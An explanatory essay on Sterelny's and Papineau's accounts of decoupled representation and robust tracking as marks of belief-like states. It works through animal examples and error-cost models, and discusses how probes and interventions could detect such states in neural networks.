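# Decoupled representation and robust tracking as markers of belief-like states

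## What a belief-like state is and how one is looked for

Decoupled representation and robust tracking are two features that some philosophers use to tell belief-like states from simple detection systems, which link one environmental signal to one specific response. A belief-like state is an inner state that carries information about the world and helps guide many kinds of behaviour. It may or may not be belief in the full human sense. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, proposed both features in 2003 in an account of how some animals moved beyond detection systems. An animal tracks a feature of the world robustly when it registers that feature through several cues, so that losing or faking one cue need not cause error. A representation is decoupled when it tracks part of the world but does not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. Sterelny wrote about animals, but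 one can also ask whether artificial neural networks have belief-like states, and researchers can record and alter those networks' inner states directly.

### The two sides of belief

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it covers whatever someone takes to be the case, even that there is a coffee mug on the desk, and it doesn't imply doubt or reflection. Suppose an elephant in the dry season has information that there is a pool to the north, behind a ridge. For this information to count as anything like a belief, it has to do two things.

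A belief-like state has to be responsive to how the world is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as more or less responsive to evidence, so that the sight of rain typically produces the belief that it is raining. If an elephant expects water beyond a ridge but climbs it and finds cracked mud, its inner state ought to change, because that state was mistaken.

A belief-like state also has to guide action, which it does only in combination with desires and other beliefs. If two elephants have the same information about a pool to the north, a thirsty one will walk north, while one that has already drunk and has a calf to keep away from the lions that hunt at pools will walk south. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also think it will keep the rain off and do not want to get wet. This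 dependence was a standard objection to defining each belief by the behaviour that goes with it, since that behaviour can't be specified without also specifying desires. *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998) describes an established conception that includes desires in the definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would best satisfy one's desires, other things being equal, if it were true.

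Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, recounts Elizabeth Anscombe's story illustrating the contrast between belief and desire. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what goes into the basket. When a list and the basket differ, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and often say that beliefs aim to track the world while desires aim to make the world match them. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject this way of distinguishing the two.

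Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, distinguishes descriptive from directive representations in a way that applies to simpler systems and doesn't refer to aims. Descriptive representations are correct when they match how things are, while directive ones are satisfied when what they represent comes about. The two kinds are useful under different conditions. A state that directs an elephant to get water is useless if the elephant already has water. A state that represents water to the north is useful only if water is there, or is likely to be there by the time the elephant arrives. A motivational state, whose function is to bring about a specific result such as food or warmth, is directive.

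### Carrying information, representing and believing

Three claims about the elephant are easy to confuse: that something in it carries information about the pool, that something in it represents the pool, and that the elephant believes the pool is there. Each claim is stronger than the one before.

Information is cheap. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense. In symbols,

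I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose the pool is equally likely to lie north or south. The uncertainty is then one bit. If some state of the elephant matches the pool's true direction nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries about 0.53 bits. If it matches half the time, it carries none.

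The formula doesn't distinguish states that are usually right from states that are usually wrong. A state that matches the pool's direction only one time in ten also carries 0.53 bits, since anyone who knew how often it was wrong could reverse it. The measure is also symmetrical, so the pool carries exactly as much information about the elephant's state as the state does about the pool. Mud on the elephant's legs carries information about water too, but nobody would say that the mud represents it.

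To represent something, a state must also be used by the system. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find that theories of representation have converged on two conditions. The state must reliably carry information about the thing represented, and that information must help guide what the system does, so that altering the state would alter the behaviour in an intelligible way. Yetman distinguishes three conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable behaviour that survives small changes in conditions, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets, but not the ink, to someone who navigates by it. If its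 owner uses it only to soak up spilled milk, it does not represent the streets either.

A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and a state can carry information and be used without meeting this condition. Suppose that a mirage sometimes puts the elephant into the same state as a real pool does. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would stand for "pool or mirage" and would never be mistaken. Millière and Buckner discuss the same puzzle using a frog whose neurons respond to flies and occasionally to bees. The usual solution is that a state represents what it has the function of registering, and that it acquired this function through a history of selection, by evolution or learning. On this view, the elephant's state is wrong when a mirage triggers it, because its function is to register pools. This matters for machines because training is also a history of selection.

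Even a state that meets all these conditions may fall well short of belief. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so the bacteria swim towards deeper water and away from the oxygen-rich surface, which is toxic to them. On Fred Dretske's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the magnets represent the direction of safe water because their function is to indicate it. The bacteria still lack full beliefs, which for Dretske require an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded disagreement over how rich the set must be as a dispute about terminology.

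Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, hold that having a belief is a matter of how a creature acts and would act, whatever produces that behavior. The experiments on neural networks rest on the opposite view, at least as a working assumption, and test for an inner state that functions as a belief.

### Two kinds of artificial system

The machines studied here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. The numbers computed this way as the network processes an input are its activations. Activations change with every input, whereas weights change during training, so activations are the natural place to look for a state that registers the current situation.

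A language model is a network that learns to predict text. Millière and Buckner describe two stages of training. In pretraining, developers give the network an enormous body of text and adjust its weights until it assigns high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. Given "the herd walked north to the", a trained model might put most of its probability on "river" or "waterhole". A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further, first on selected examples of good responses and then on responses that people have ranked. Experimenters can also fine-tune a model, for instance to teach it that a certain waterhole has dried up and then see what else changes in its answers.

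A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting. For example, a robot controlled by a neural network might be trained in a field with a pond. After each action, the training program gives it a reward, a number its designers have defined, which here is high at the water's edge and zero elsewhere. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, so that it collects more reward. This procedure doesn't determine what the policy must contain. The robot might directly store how much reward each action has brought, as model-free agents do, or work that out from stored information about the layout of the field, as model-based agents do. Reward shapes the policy, as thirst and death shaped the elephant's ancestors, but the robot need not have any state that represents reward.

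The two kinds overlap because developers often use reinforcement learning in the later training of language models, with rewards based on human rankings.

### Reading information out and showing its use

The most common tool for finding information in a network is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the network's activations. In Yetman's example, an experimenter feeds English and French sentences into a translation model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a probe to identify the language from them. Training adjusts the probe slightly after each mistake until its error levels off. If the probe then identifies the language of new sentences correctly, the layer carries information about the language. To look for information about the pond's position in the robot's network, one would record the activations on many runs and train a probe to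 predict the position from them.

A probe with enough capacity may itself compute the property it is meant to detect, so experimenters keep probes small. They also use control tasks, in which the probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe that learns these labels as easily as the real ones is memorising. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the property, because a different probe might have succeeded.

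Even a perfect probe leaves the important question open, and a toy case is enough to see why. Let the pond lie either to the left or to the right of the robot, and let the network have just two activations, *a* and *b*. The first comes from a humidity sensor, the second from a camera that picks out reeds. Both equal +1 when the pond is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The wheels follow the rule

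turn = (0 × *a*) + (1 × *b*),

where a positive result means a left turn. A probe on *a* names the pond's side correctly every time, and so does a probe on *b*. Each activation carries the full one bit. But *a* has no effect on the wheels; perhaps it is left over from an earlier stage of training in which the network had to forecast rain. The probes' scores cannot reveal this, because they are identical.

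An intervention can test whether the robot steers by *a* or *b*. It changes a network's activations to check whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose the pond is on the left. If the robot still turns left when *a* is set to −1, but turns right, away from the water, when *b* is set to −1 instead, that is evidence that it steers by *b*.

Real networks contain information that a probe can read but that their behaviour does not depend on. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced an extensive catalogue of the information in activations. Elazar and colleagues (2021) added a test of whether a model uses that information. They removed the direction in the activations from which a probe read a feature, then measured how much the model's performance changed.

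Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran tests of this kind on small networks that complete strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a network must track which opening bracket needs to be closed next. Probes could recover the depth of nesting, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, but removing the depth information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the network's link from a closing bracket back to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link.

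This result needs qualifying. The networks had only two layers, and further interventions by the same researchers indicated that the depth and distance information does help to compute where the network looks. The earlier intervention showed that the behaviour did not depend on the information at the place where it was removed, which is weaker than showing that the network never used it. Yetman gives a general reason for such caution. If two states are each sufficient for a behaviour, removing one changes nothing even though both were at work, just as a house set alight by both a grease fire and a lightning strike would still have burned down with only one of them. An intervention that changes the behaviour is therefore better evidence than one that does not. Even then, the altered state may carry several kinds of information, and the experimenter has to show that the relevant kind caused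 the change.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping activations in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from the activations for the objects, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer.

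In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model and broke its readout into component features. The features that aligned best with the probe were not necessarily the ones the model used, and identifying the ones it did use required an intervention.

A probe and an intervention can together test for error. Millière and Buckner describe the method with a model that chooses a plural verb for a singular subject, but it would also apply to the robot. If the robot turns left when the pond is on the right, a probe can show whether *b* had the value for "left". If it did, and setting *b* to the value for "right" sends the robot to the water, the mistake was probably in what *b* registered and not in the wheels.

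There is good reason to say that a robot that passes all these tests represents where the pond is. But *b* does only one thing: it turns the wheels towards the water, whether the robot's tank is empty or full, and it would do so even if the robot had to stay dry. The bacterium's magnets work in much the same way. The elephant's information can lead it to the pool or keep it away, depending on the elephant's other internal states. Philosophers who think this difference matters disagree about which feature separates a belief-like state from a mere detector. Their proposals include the number of cues behind a state, its freedom from any one response, the variety of motives it can serve, and its ability to represent things that are absent.

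## Sterelny: from detection systems to decoupled representations

The robot by the pond has one activation that registers where the water is, and the robot uses that information for only one thing. In *Thought in a hostile world* (2003), Sterelny starts from animals that work much like this. He then asks what would have to change for such an animal to have anything like a belief, and when natural selection would favour that change.

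### Cognition and environmental complexity

Sterelny builds on a proposal by Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, that cognition has the function of helping an agent cope with a complex environment. Godfrey-Smith (2012) calls this the environmental complexity thesis in *Naturalism and teleology*, a chapter first published in a 1996 book.

The philosopher David Spurrett explains in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that an environment is complex for an organism when it varies in ways that matter to that organism. Whether a distant pool holds water this month matters a lot to an elephant but hardly at all to a lizard that gets its water from insects. Where little of importance varies, a fixed response to some easily detected feature is enough, as moths' responses to light worked well enough until people introduced candles.

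Cognition uses a lot of energy, so the thesis doesn't predict that it will evolve wherever the environment is complex. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths report in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* that a blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of the fly's energy. Some organisms cope with variation without using information at all. A poisonous animal is protected whether or not a predator is near, though it has to produce the poison all the time. Selection favours cognition only if the benefits of better behaviour outweigh the resources cognition uses, and a lineage can acquire it only by modifying what it already has.

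A reviewer of Godfrey-Smith's book in Times Higher Education complained that it paid far too little attention to the social world, which many biologists regard as the main reason primates have large brains. Sterelny's version of the thesis gives other organisms a central place. Unlike weather and terrain, organisms can gain from misleading one another, which makes them a different source of complexity.

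### Detection systems and their weakness

Sterelny's example of a detection system, which links one signal to one response, is the cockroach. A striking toad's head pushes a gust of air in front of it. Fine hairs on the cockroach register the gust, and the cockroach runs without needing any information about what moved the air. Spurrett (2015), who follows Sterelny's account in *The Natural History of Desire*, adds that a person swinging a magazine sets off the same response.

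Ants are another example. Their decaying corpses give off oleic acid, and Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, describes how some ants respond by carrying the corpse out of the nest. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the states behind such responses "pushmi-pullyu" representations because each one both registers a situation and directs a response to it, or, in Shea's terms, is both descriptive and directive. The ant doesn't have one state that registers a corpse and another that makes it want a clean nest.

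It isn't certain that any animal has a detection system in the strict sense. Spurrett points out that some of Sterelny's own examples are more flexible than the definition allows. Sterelny also thinks an animal can acquire a detection system by simple associative learning, so the term doesn't just mean "innate reflex". The concept is useful as an idealisation because it lets us start from the simplest possible mechanism and ask what benefits and drawbacks each addition would have.

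Detection systems take few resources to build and run, but other animals can exploit them. A firefly finds mates by approaching the flash pattern of its own species, and predators that produce the same pattern lure it to its death. Ants recognise intruders by their lack of the colony's chemical signals. Certain parasitic beetles imitate those signals and the gestures ants use to ask each other for food, so the ants feed them instead of attacking. In each case the animal responds well to the situation that normally produces the cue, but something else can produce the cue too.

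### Transparent, translucent and hostile environments

How well a detection system works therefore depends on the animal's environment. Sterelny calls an environment informationally transparent when it has "simple and reliable correspondences between sensory cues and functional properties". Functional properties are those that matter to the animal, such as being edible, dangerous or a possible mate. If nearly every sudden gust at ground level comes from a predator, the cockroach's environment is transparent in this respect, and running from gusts is a good policy.

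In a translucent environment, how things look corresponds only loosely to their function. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, describes two ways this happens: things with similar functions can look different, and things with different functions can look alike. For example, a ripe fruit may be red on one tree and green on another, and a poisonous berry may closely resemble an edible one, so an animal cannot rely on a single colour to identify food.

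An environment is hostile when other organisms produce the misleading appearances. Camouflage hides predators and prey from each other, and the firefly's enemies send a false signal. Browne describes this as pollution of the environment in which animals acquire knowledge. The difference between hostile and merely translucent environments matters for evolution because a deceiver can evolve in response to its victim. If fireflies became choosier about flashes, selection would favour predators that imitated the flashes more exactly.

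These terms describe how an animal's surroundings relate to its senses and needs, so more than one can apply to the same place. For ants, the same nest may be transparent with respect to corpses but hostile with respect to intruders.

Sterelny predicts that selection will favour two additions to the detection system if the benefits of more discriminating behaviour would outweigh its drawbacks and the lineage has the means to develop it. He doesn't claim that translucency or hostility always leads to better cognition. The additions are robust tracking, which affects the cues an animal responds to, and response breadth, which affects what the animal can do about what it has registered.

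### Robust tracking and the value of a second cue

Reed warblers illustrate robust tracking. Cuckoos lay eggs in their nests, and a warbler that fails to notice raises a cuckoo chick. The eggs are hard to tell apart, but the warbler uses several sources of evidence: an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. The warbler can therefore still detect a cuckoo egg of the right colour if it was laid at the wrong time. Browne notes that an animal with several cues can also combine them to reach a conclusion.

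Sterelny had already distinguished detection from representation in essays collected in 2001. According to Metapsychology's review of the collection, *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, he held that an animal represents a feature, rather than merely detecting it, once it can track that feature through several channels. By that standard the warbler represents the cuckoo's egg, though it uses the information only to decide whether to reject the egg.

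A calculation with invented figures gives an idea of what an extra cue is worth. Suppose that a toad attacks a cockroach on 1% of occasions, that a gust accompanies 90% of attacks, and that a gust also occurs on 10% of the occasions when there is no attack. Out of 10,000 occasions, 100 are attacks, and the gust gives away 90 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless, but 990 of them produce a gust. The cockroach therefore feels 1,080 gusts, and only 90 come from a toad. In symbols,

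P(attack | gust) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083.

Let *B* be the value of escaping an attack and *C* be what the cockroach loses by running, whether or not there is a toad. Running at every gust is better than ignoring them all if P(attack | gust) × *B* is greater than *C*. When P(attack | gust) is 8.3%, *B* has to be more than 12 times *C*. It may well be, since a cockroach that fails to escape dies. In that case the cockroach does best to run at every gust, even though there is no attack eleven times out of twelve.

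Now suppose that the cockroach can also see a looming shadow, and that it runs only when gust and shadow occur together. The shadow accompanies every attack that the gust signals, but only one in ten of the harmless gusts. The cockroach still responds to 90 attacks, while its false alarms drop from 990 to 99, or from 10% of harmless occasions to 1%. The chance that an attack is under way when it runs rises to 90 in 189, or 47.6%. Running is now worthwhile if the cockroach gains at least 2.1 times as much from escaping an attack as it loses by running. An animal that previously had to ignore gusts, because it lost too much by running, can now benefit from responding to those accompanied by a shadow.

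This example favors the shadow by assuming that it is present in every attack that the gust detects. If the shadow is missing in one in ten of those attacks, the cockroach responds to 81 attacks instead of 90, and an attack is under way 45% of the time when it runs. Compared with running at every gust, the stricter rule avoids 900 flights but loses nine escapes, so it is worse whenever one escape matters more than avoiding 100 flights. For small animals with lethal enemies, a detection system that is easily triggered can be better than a more selective one.

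Turner and colleagues help to explain this by distinguishing discrimination, an animal's capacity to tell two situations apart, from bias, its readiness to respond to evidence of a given strength. In their example, a reed warbler's discrimination is its ability to distinguish cuckoo eggs by colour, and its bias is its tendency to evict an egg of a particular colour. Detecting shadows as well as gusts improves the cockroach's discrimination. Requiring both cues also changes its bias by making it less ready to run. The added information can't hurt a cockroach that uses it well, since it could still run at every gust, but the cockroach has to grow and maintain the eyes.

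### Response breadth

An animal has response breadth when it can respond to one registered fact in several ways. The cockroach and the warbler have little of it. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, reports Sterelny's initial example, in which a vervet monkey recognises a martial eagle, a large bird of prey. The vervet may hide, get ready to fight or simply become more alert, depending on what else it has registered and, as Spurrett notes, perhaps also on its own condition.

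Robust tracking and response breadth can vary independently, so they define four kinds of system.

| | One response | Several responses |
|---|---|---|
| **One cue** | Cockroach fleeing a gust; ant removing a corpse; firefly approaching a flash | Possible in principle, but unlikely to evolve, in Sterelny's view |
| **Several cues** | Reed warbler judging an egg | Vervet that has recognised a martial eagle |

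The vervet's place in the table depends on the assumption that it recognises the eagle by several cues. Papineau describes the monkey's range of responses but not the cues it uses. The robot by the pond belongs with the cockroach, but it would belong with the warbler if its wheels responded to the humidity sensor as well as the camera.

The cell for one cue and several responses contains no animal. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post about the book, gives Sterelny's reason. Tracking by a single cue is comparatively unreliable, and an animal that used one state to guide many kinds of behaviour would need more reliable tracking. If the gust that makes the cockroach flee also determined where it fed and laid its eggs, every passing breeze would disrupt all three activities.

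### What "decoupled" means

Sterelny defines decoupled representations on page 39 of the book as states that track the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". The elephant's information about the pool fits this definition because it can lead the elephant either north or south. Sterelny calls accurate states of this kind a "fuel for success" because an animal can use the same information in many different activities.

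Sterelny calls these states belief-like, and Spurrett's later paper explains that this implies little. An animal need not be able to introspect them. They may only label things, without combining into complex thoughts as a person's beliefs do, and may support only modest inferences. The term allows for stages between a reflex and whatever a philosopher would accept as full belief.

The definition mentions neither the number of cues nor the number of responses, and readers have connected it to Sterelny's two additions in different ways. Spurrett takes decoupled representation to result from combining robust tracking with response breadth, while Papineau treats response breadth as the crucial criterion. On Papineau's reading, but not Spurrett's, an animal that used a single cue to guide many kinds of behaviour would have a decoupled representation.

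Sterelny's wording supports Papineau's reading. On page 34 he writes that decoupled representation evolves as response breadth increases and is "nothing but very broad-banded response". The book's structure supports this reading too, since robust tracking comes at the end of the chapter on detection systems, while decoupled representation and response breadth open the next one. Sterelny also grants that tracking by one cue could in principle produce decoupled representations, which would be impossible if robust tracking were part of the definition. Spurrett's reading is still a good description of what Sterelny expects to find in nature. Response breadth makes a state decoupled, and robust tracking makes it reliable enough for broad use. A test of whether an animal or a network has decoupled representations should therefore measure response breadth first and treat robust tracking as supporting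 evidence.

*Decoupled Representation* questions whether response breadth and decoupling are the same. An animal might choose among many options by responding to immediate stimuli, each specific to one function, and so behave in many ways without any decoupled state. Another might use long-term memory to decide between only two options. The memory example is a weak objection to Sterelny, because the animal may later use the same memory to guide quite different behaviour. The example of immediate stimuli is a more serious objection. It resembles one that Sterelny mentions in a footnote, that the vervet may simply be making finer discriminations, each with its own response. Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, rejects the definition altogether as an account of belief-like states.

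### Errors, reliability and base rates

Sterelny also argues that when a tracking state drives only one type of behaviour, selection can favour a mechanism that makes more errors, provided the errors do little harm. A cockroach loses a little feeding time if it runs from a breeze, but it dies if it ignores a toad. When a state no longer drives one specific behaviour, there is no longer a reason to reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, so selection should favour the more reliable mechanism. Sterelny presents this contrast as a conjecture.

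For example, a vervet monkey that mistakes a harmless bird for an eagle loses little if it only looks up, but more if it abandons a tree full of fruit. A bias that suited one of these responses would be wrong for the other. The monkey would do better to register the bird as accurately as it can and set a separate threshold for each response, so that weak evidence makes it look up but only strong evidence makes it leave the tree.

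Autzen tested both parts of the conjecture with a mathematical model, beginning with states that drive a single behaviour. He compares two mechanisms for detecting predators. Mechanism A misses 10% of predators and gives a false alarm on 5% of the occasions when there is none. Mechanism B misses 5% and gives a false alarm on 10%. In his example, a correct response has a fitness payoff of 1, a false alarm 0.5 and a miss 0.1. A miss therefore costs 0.9 and a false alarm 0.5. If *p* is the probability that a predator is present, *m* the rate of misses and *f* the rate of false alarms, his formula for expected fitness comes to

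1 − 0.9*pm* − 0.5(1 − *p*)*f*.

When predators are present half the time, mechanism A scores 0.943 and mechanism B 0.953. Selection favours B, which makes more errors of the less harmful kind, as Sterelny's argument suggests. When predators are present on only 1% of occasions, A scores 0.974 and B 0.950, so selection favours A. Each error does the same harm as before, but an animal now has fewer chances to miss a predator and more chances to raise a false alarm. With these payoffs, B is better only when predators are present more than about 36% of the time.

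On this basis Autzen accuses Sterelny of the base-rate fallacy, which is reasoning about errors while ignoring how common the underlying conditions are. The cockroach with its 10% false alarms shows how much base rates matter. If toads attacked on half of all occasions instead of 1%, and the cue and the hairs that register it stayed the same, a gust would mean an attack 90% of the time instead of 8.3%. Running would then be worthwhile if the benefit of escape were just over 1.1 times what the cockroach loses by running.

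Autzen makes a similar calculation for cockroaches, using mechanism A's error rates. If predators are present on 1% of occasions, one is there about 15% of the time when the cockroach runs (Autzen prints 0.16, but his figures give 0.154). If predators are present on half of occasions, one is there 95% of the time when it runs. If they are present on fewer than roughly 5% of occasions, most of the cockroach's runs are false alarms.

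The seriousness of the charge depends on how one reads Sterelny's sentence. Autzen takes it as a general rule that selection favours the mechanism with more false alarms if and only if false alarms are less harmful than misses. That rule is false. But Sterelny wrote that selection "can" favour such a mechanism, and Autzen agrees. Sterelny does not specify the conditions under which selection will favour it.

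Autzen's repair is to assume that predators are as likely to be present as absent. The base rates then cancel out, and comparing the costs is enough to decide between the mechanisms. This works for A and B because they have the same two error rates, reversed. It wouldn't work for a mechanism that avoided a few misses but produced a great many more false alarms. Equal probability is also a strong assumption, since most animals are not under attack half the time. Autzen considers building the base rates into the definition of cost, which would make Sterelny's rule true, but rejects this because it is unintuitive and because biologists usually keep costs and probabilities separate.

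In a 2024 model, Turner and colleagues treat the costs of errors and the probability of a predator as separate quantities and combine them in one ratio. They multiply the cost of a false alarm by the probability that no predator is present, then divide by the cost of a miss times the probability that one is present. With Autzen's payoffs, this ratio is about 0.56 when predators are present half the time and 55 when they are present 1% of the time. Mechanism B does better when the ratio is below 1, and mechanism A does better when it is above 1.

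Turner and colleagues measure environmental complexity by this ratio when it lies between 0 and 1. When the ratio is near 1, both kinds of error matter, so an animal gains by matching its behaviour to the situation. When it is near 0, avoiding predators matters far more than anything else, and a jellyfish that always swims briskly does about as well as one that waits for a sign of danger. They also find that animals with poor sensors can begin to use information only if their bias makes up for the sensors' errors. This supports Sterelny's view that bias is useful in simple systems, and explains its usefulness by both base rates and the consequences of errors.

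Sterelny's claim about decoupled states needs a definition of reliability, because a mechanism can have few misses but many false alarms. Autzen counts one mechanism as more reliable than another if it is better on one kind of error and no worse on the other. This definition can't rank A and B, because each is better on a different kind of error. He then extends the model to animals whose behaviour depends on background information as well as on the tracking state. Among mechanisms that can be ranked, he finds that fitness rises as the rate of misses falls, so selection favours reliability here, as Sterelny conjectured.

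The support is only partial. Suppose an animal takes evasive action 80% of the time when it registers a predator and 20% of the time when it registers none. In Autzen's model, the benefit of reducing misses is proportional to the difference between these percentages, here 60 points. The difference is 100 points for an animal whose tracking state fully determines its behaviour and zero for one that acts the same way whatever it registers, in which case selection doesn't favour reliability at all. So loosening the link between tracking and behaviour weakens selection for reliability, and a detection system is under more pressure to be accurate than a decoupled state is.

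That would be a serious problem for Sterelny if the model captured what response breadth is for, but in the model the payoff of a behaviour depends only on whether a predator is present. Background information therefore makes the animal's behaviour vary without making it more appropriate. Sterelny's vervet hides in some circumstances and merely watches in others because those are the better responses. A fairer test would let the payoffs depend on the background information too. Autzen has shown that decoupling doesn't guarantee selection for reliability, but he has left open whether decoupling promotes such selection in the cases Sterelny had in mind.

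### Whether belief talk describes anything inside

Sterelny's larger aim was to find out how everyday talk of beliefs and desires relates to the way minds work. He considers what he calls the Simple Coordination Thesis, which says that our everyday concepts amount to a theory of how human cognition is organised, that we use this theory to interpret one another, and that we often predict people's behaviour successfully because the theory is largely true. Eliminativists reject this thesis because they think talk of beliefs and desires is false, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects it because he thinks such talk was never meant to describe inner organisation.

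Sterelny rejects both eliminativism and Dennett's view about belief because he thinks people have decoupled representations. If selection has produced inner states that track the world and are available for many kinds of behaviour, then people have inner states with roughly the features we attribute to beliefs. Belief talk is then approximately true, contrary to eliminativism, and it is true because of how people are organised inside, contrary to Dennett. An observer could predict the behaviour of both the cockroach and the vervet by supposing that each believes a predator is near. On Sterelny's account, only the vervet has a state that fits this description, and the difference would show up in situations that called for something other than flight.

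This defence of belief is limited. Decoupled representations need not have every feature that a version of the Simple Coordination Thesis ascribes to beliefs, and Sterelny is much closer to eliminativism about desire. He also doubts that everyday psychology is the right tool for studying animals. The philosopher Susan Hurley proposed classifying animals' control systems by how far the animals are intentional agents. In his reply, *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agreed that there is much between such agents and mere stimulus-response machines, but doubted that everyday concepts could map it. His own method is to describe the control systems first and then see which of them resemble belief.

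### When decoupling evolved

Sterelny conjectures that fully decoupled representations may not have appeared until great apes began to keep track of what other individuals know and think. Papineau reports that Sterelny considers two candidates that could be widespread among animals, knowledge of space and of causes, but finds no clear evidence that either supports a broad range of responses. For example, an insect might store the direction of its nest and use it only to get home.

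The social world suits his account because it combines hostility with a need for varied responses. Members of a group conceal things and mislead one another, so no single cue to what they know is reliable. The appropriate response to what they know also varies with the situation. An ape that registers that a rival has seen some fruit might race for it, wait until the rival has gone, or forage elsewhere.

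Direct evidence for any date is scarce. Browne begins his discussion of the book with the geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1990 verdict that we know essentially nothing about how our cognitive capacities evolved. Browne considers this too pessimistic in light of Sterelny's work, but Sterelny mainly argues about what selection would favour under given conditions. His argument doesn't establish whether a particular lineage faced those conditions and had the means to respond.

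Papineau notices that the late date is also hard to reconcile with Sterelny's own example. Vervets are monkeys, not apes, and recognising an eagle already leads them to respond in several different ways. If that is enough for decoupling, then decoupling evolved well before the great apes. To keep the late date, Sterelny would have to require a much broader range of responses than hiding, preparing to fight and keeping watch. But breadth is a matter of degree, and there is no obvious point at which a state becomes decoupled.

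## Papineau: one representation serving many motives

An animal has response breadth only if a single inner state leads to its several responses, and the vervet monkey may not meet that condition. Sterelny raises the problem in a footnote and credits it to Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith. When the monkey hides from one martial eagle, gets ready to fight another and watches a third, it may be registering three different things, such as an eagle about to strike, an eagle at middle distance and an eagle far away. If each percept has its own fixed response, the monkey has three detection systems and eyesight good enough to tell the cases apart, but it lacks response breadth.

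Sterelny answers that the monkey's representation of the eagle simply as an eagle is still not tied to any one response, since it plays a part in all three. Papineau accepts this but objects that it makes decoupling depend on how finely one describes the animal's information. "Eagle" leads to several responses, while "eagle, close, with cover nearby" may lead to only one. Papineau wants a kind of decoupling that doesn't disappear when the description includes more of what the animal has registered.

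### A state with no effects of its own

Papineau proposes to call a representation decoupled if the response it leads to varies with the animal's motivational state. Suppose an animal sees a fruit tree. If it wants to cool down, it shelters in the shade, and if it is hungry, it climbs the tree to look for food. More detail about the tree won't remove this difference, because the animal can act differently on two occasions even when it sees the same tree from the same spot.

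On Papineau's view, a belief-like state, unlike a motivational one, has no specific effect of its own. Its function is to indicate the current circumstances, and so which response will serve whichever motive is active. His criterion therefore concerns how many ends the state can serve. Two responses are enough if they serve different ends, but a monkey that used its recognition of an eagle in ten ways, all to avoid being eaten, would not yet meet the criterion, despite its response breadth.

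Papineau therefore expects decoupled representations to be much more common than Sterelny does, though he warns against assuming that they are everywhere. An animal might seek shade in response to the shadow under the tree and climb in response to the fruit, with each percept producing only one response. Frogs seem to work like this. A frog uses one kind of visual information to catch prey, another to avoid obstacles and a third to jump away from looming threats, and damage to its visual system can impair some of these abilities while sparing others. It could behave differently when hungry and when threatened without any one state guiding both behaviours. Applying the criterion requires showing that the same state is involved on both occasions, which is hard to do from behaviour alone.

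### Learning a response and learning what it brings

An animal that learns does not necessarily meet the criterion. Papineau distinguishes two ways of learning from reward. In stimulus-response learning, an animal associates a stimulus with a behaviour without registering what the behaviour is good for. In response-outcome learning, it also registers which outcome the behaviour produces.

Suppose an animal has received food for pressing a lever when a bell rings. After stimulus-response learning, it will press whenever it hears the bell, hungry or not. After response-outcome learning, it will press only when it is hungry. Papineau then imagines a rat that, on hearing the bell, presses the lever if it is hungry and pulls a chain if it is thirsty. This rat's representation of the bell is decoupled in his sense.

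Stimulus-response learning can't produce this kind of decoupling, since the behaviour it produces doesn't depend on the animal's motives. Papineau points out that such learning can still produce response breadth, because an animal can learn to do one thing when it sees a fruit tree far away and another when it sees one nearby. An animal could therefore meet Sterelny's test without meeting Papineau's.

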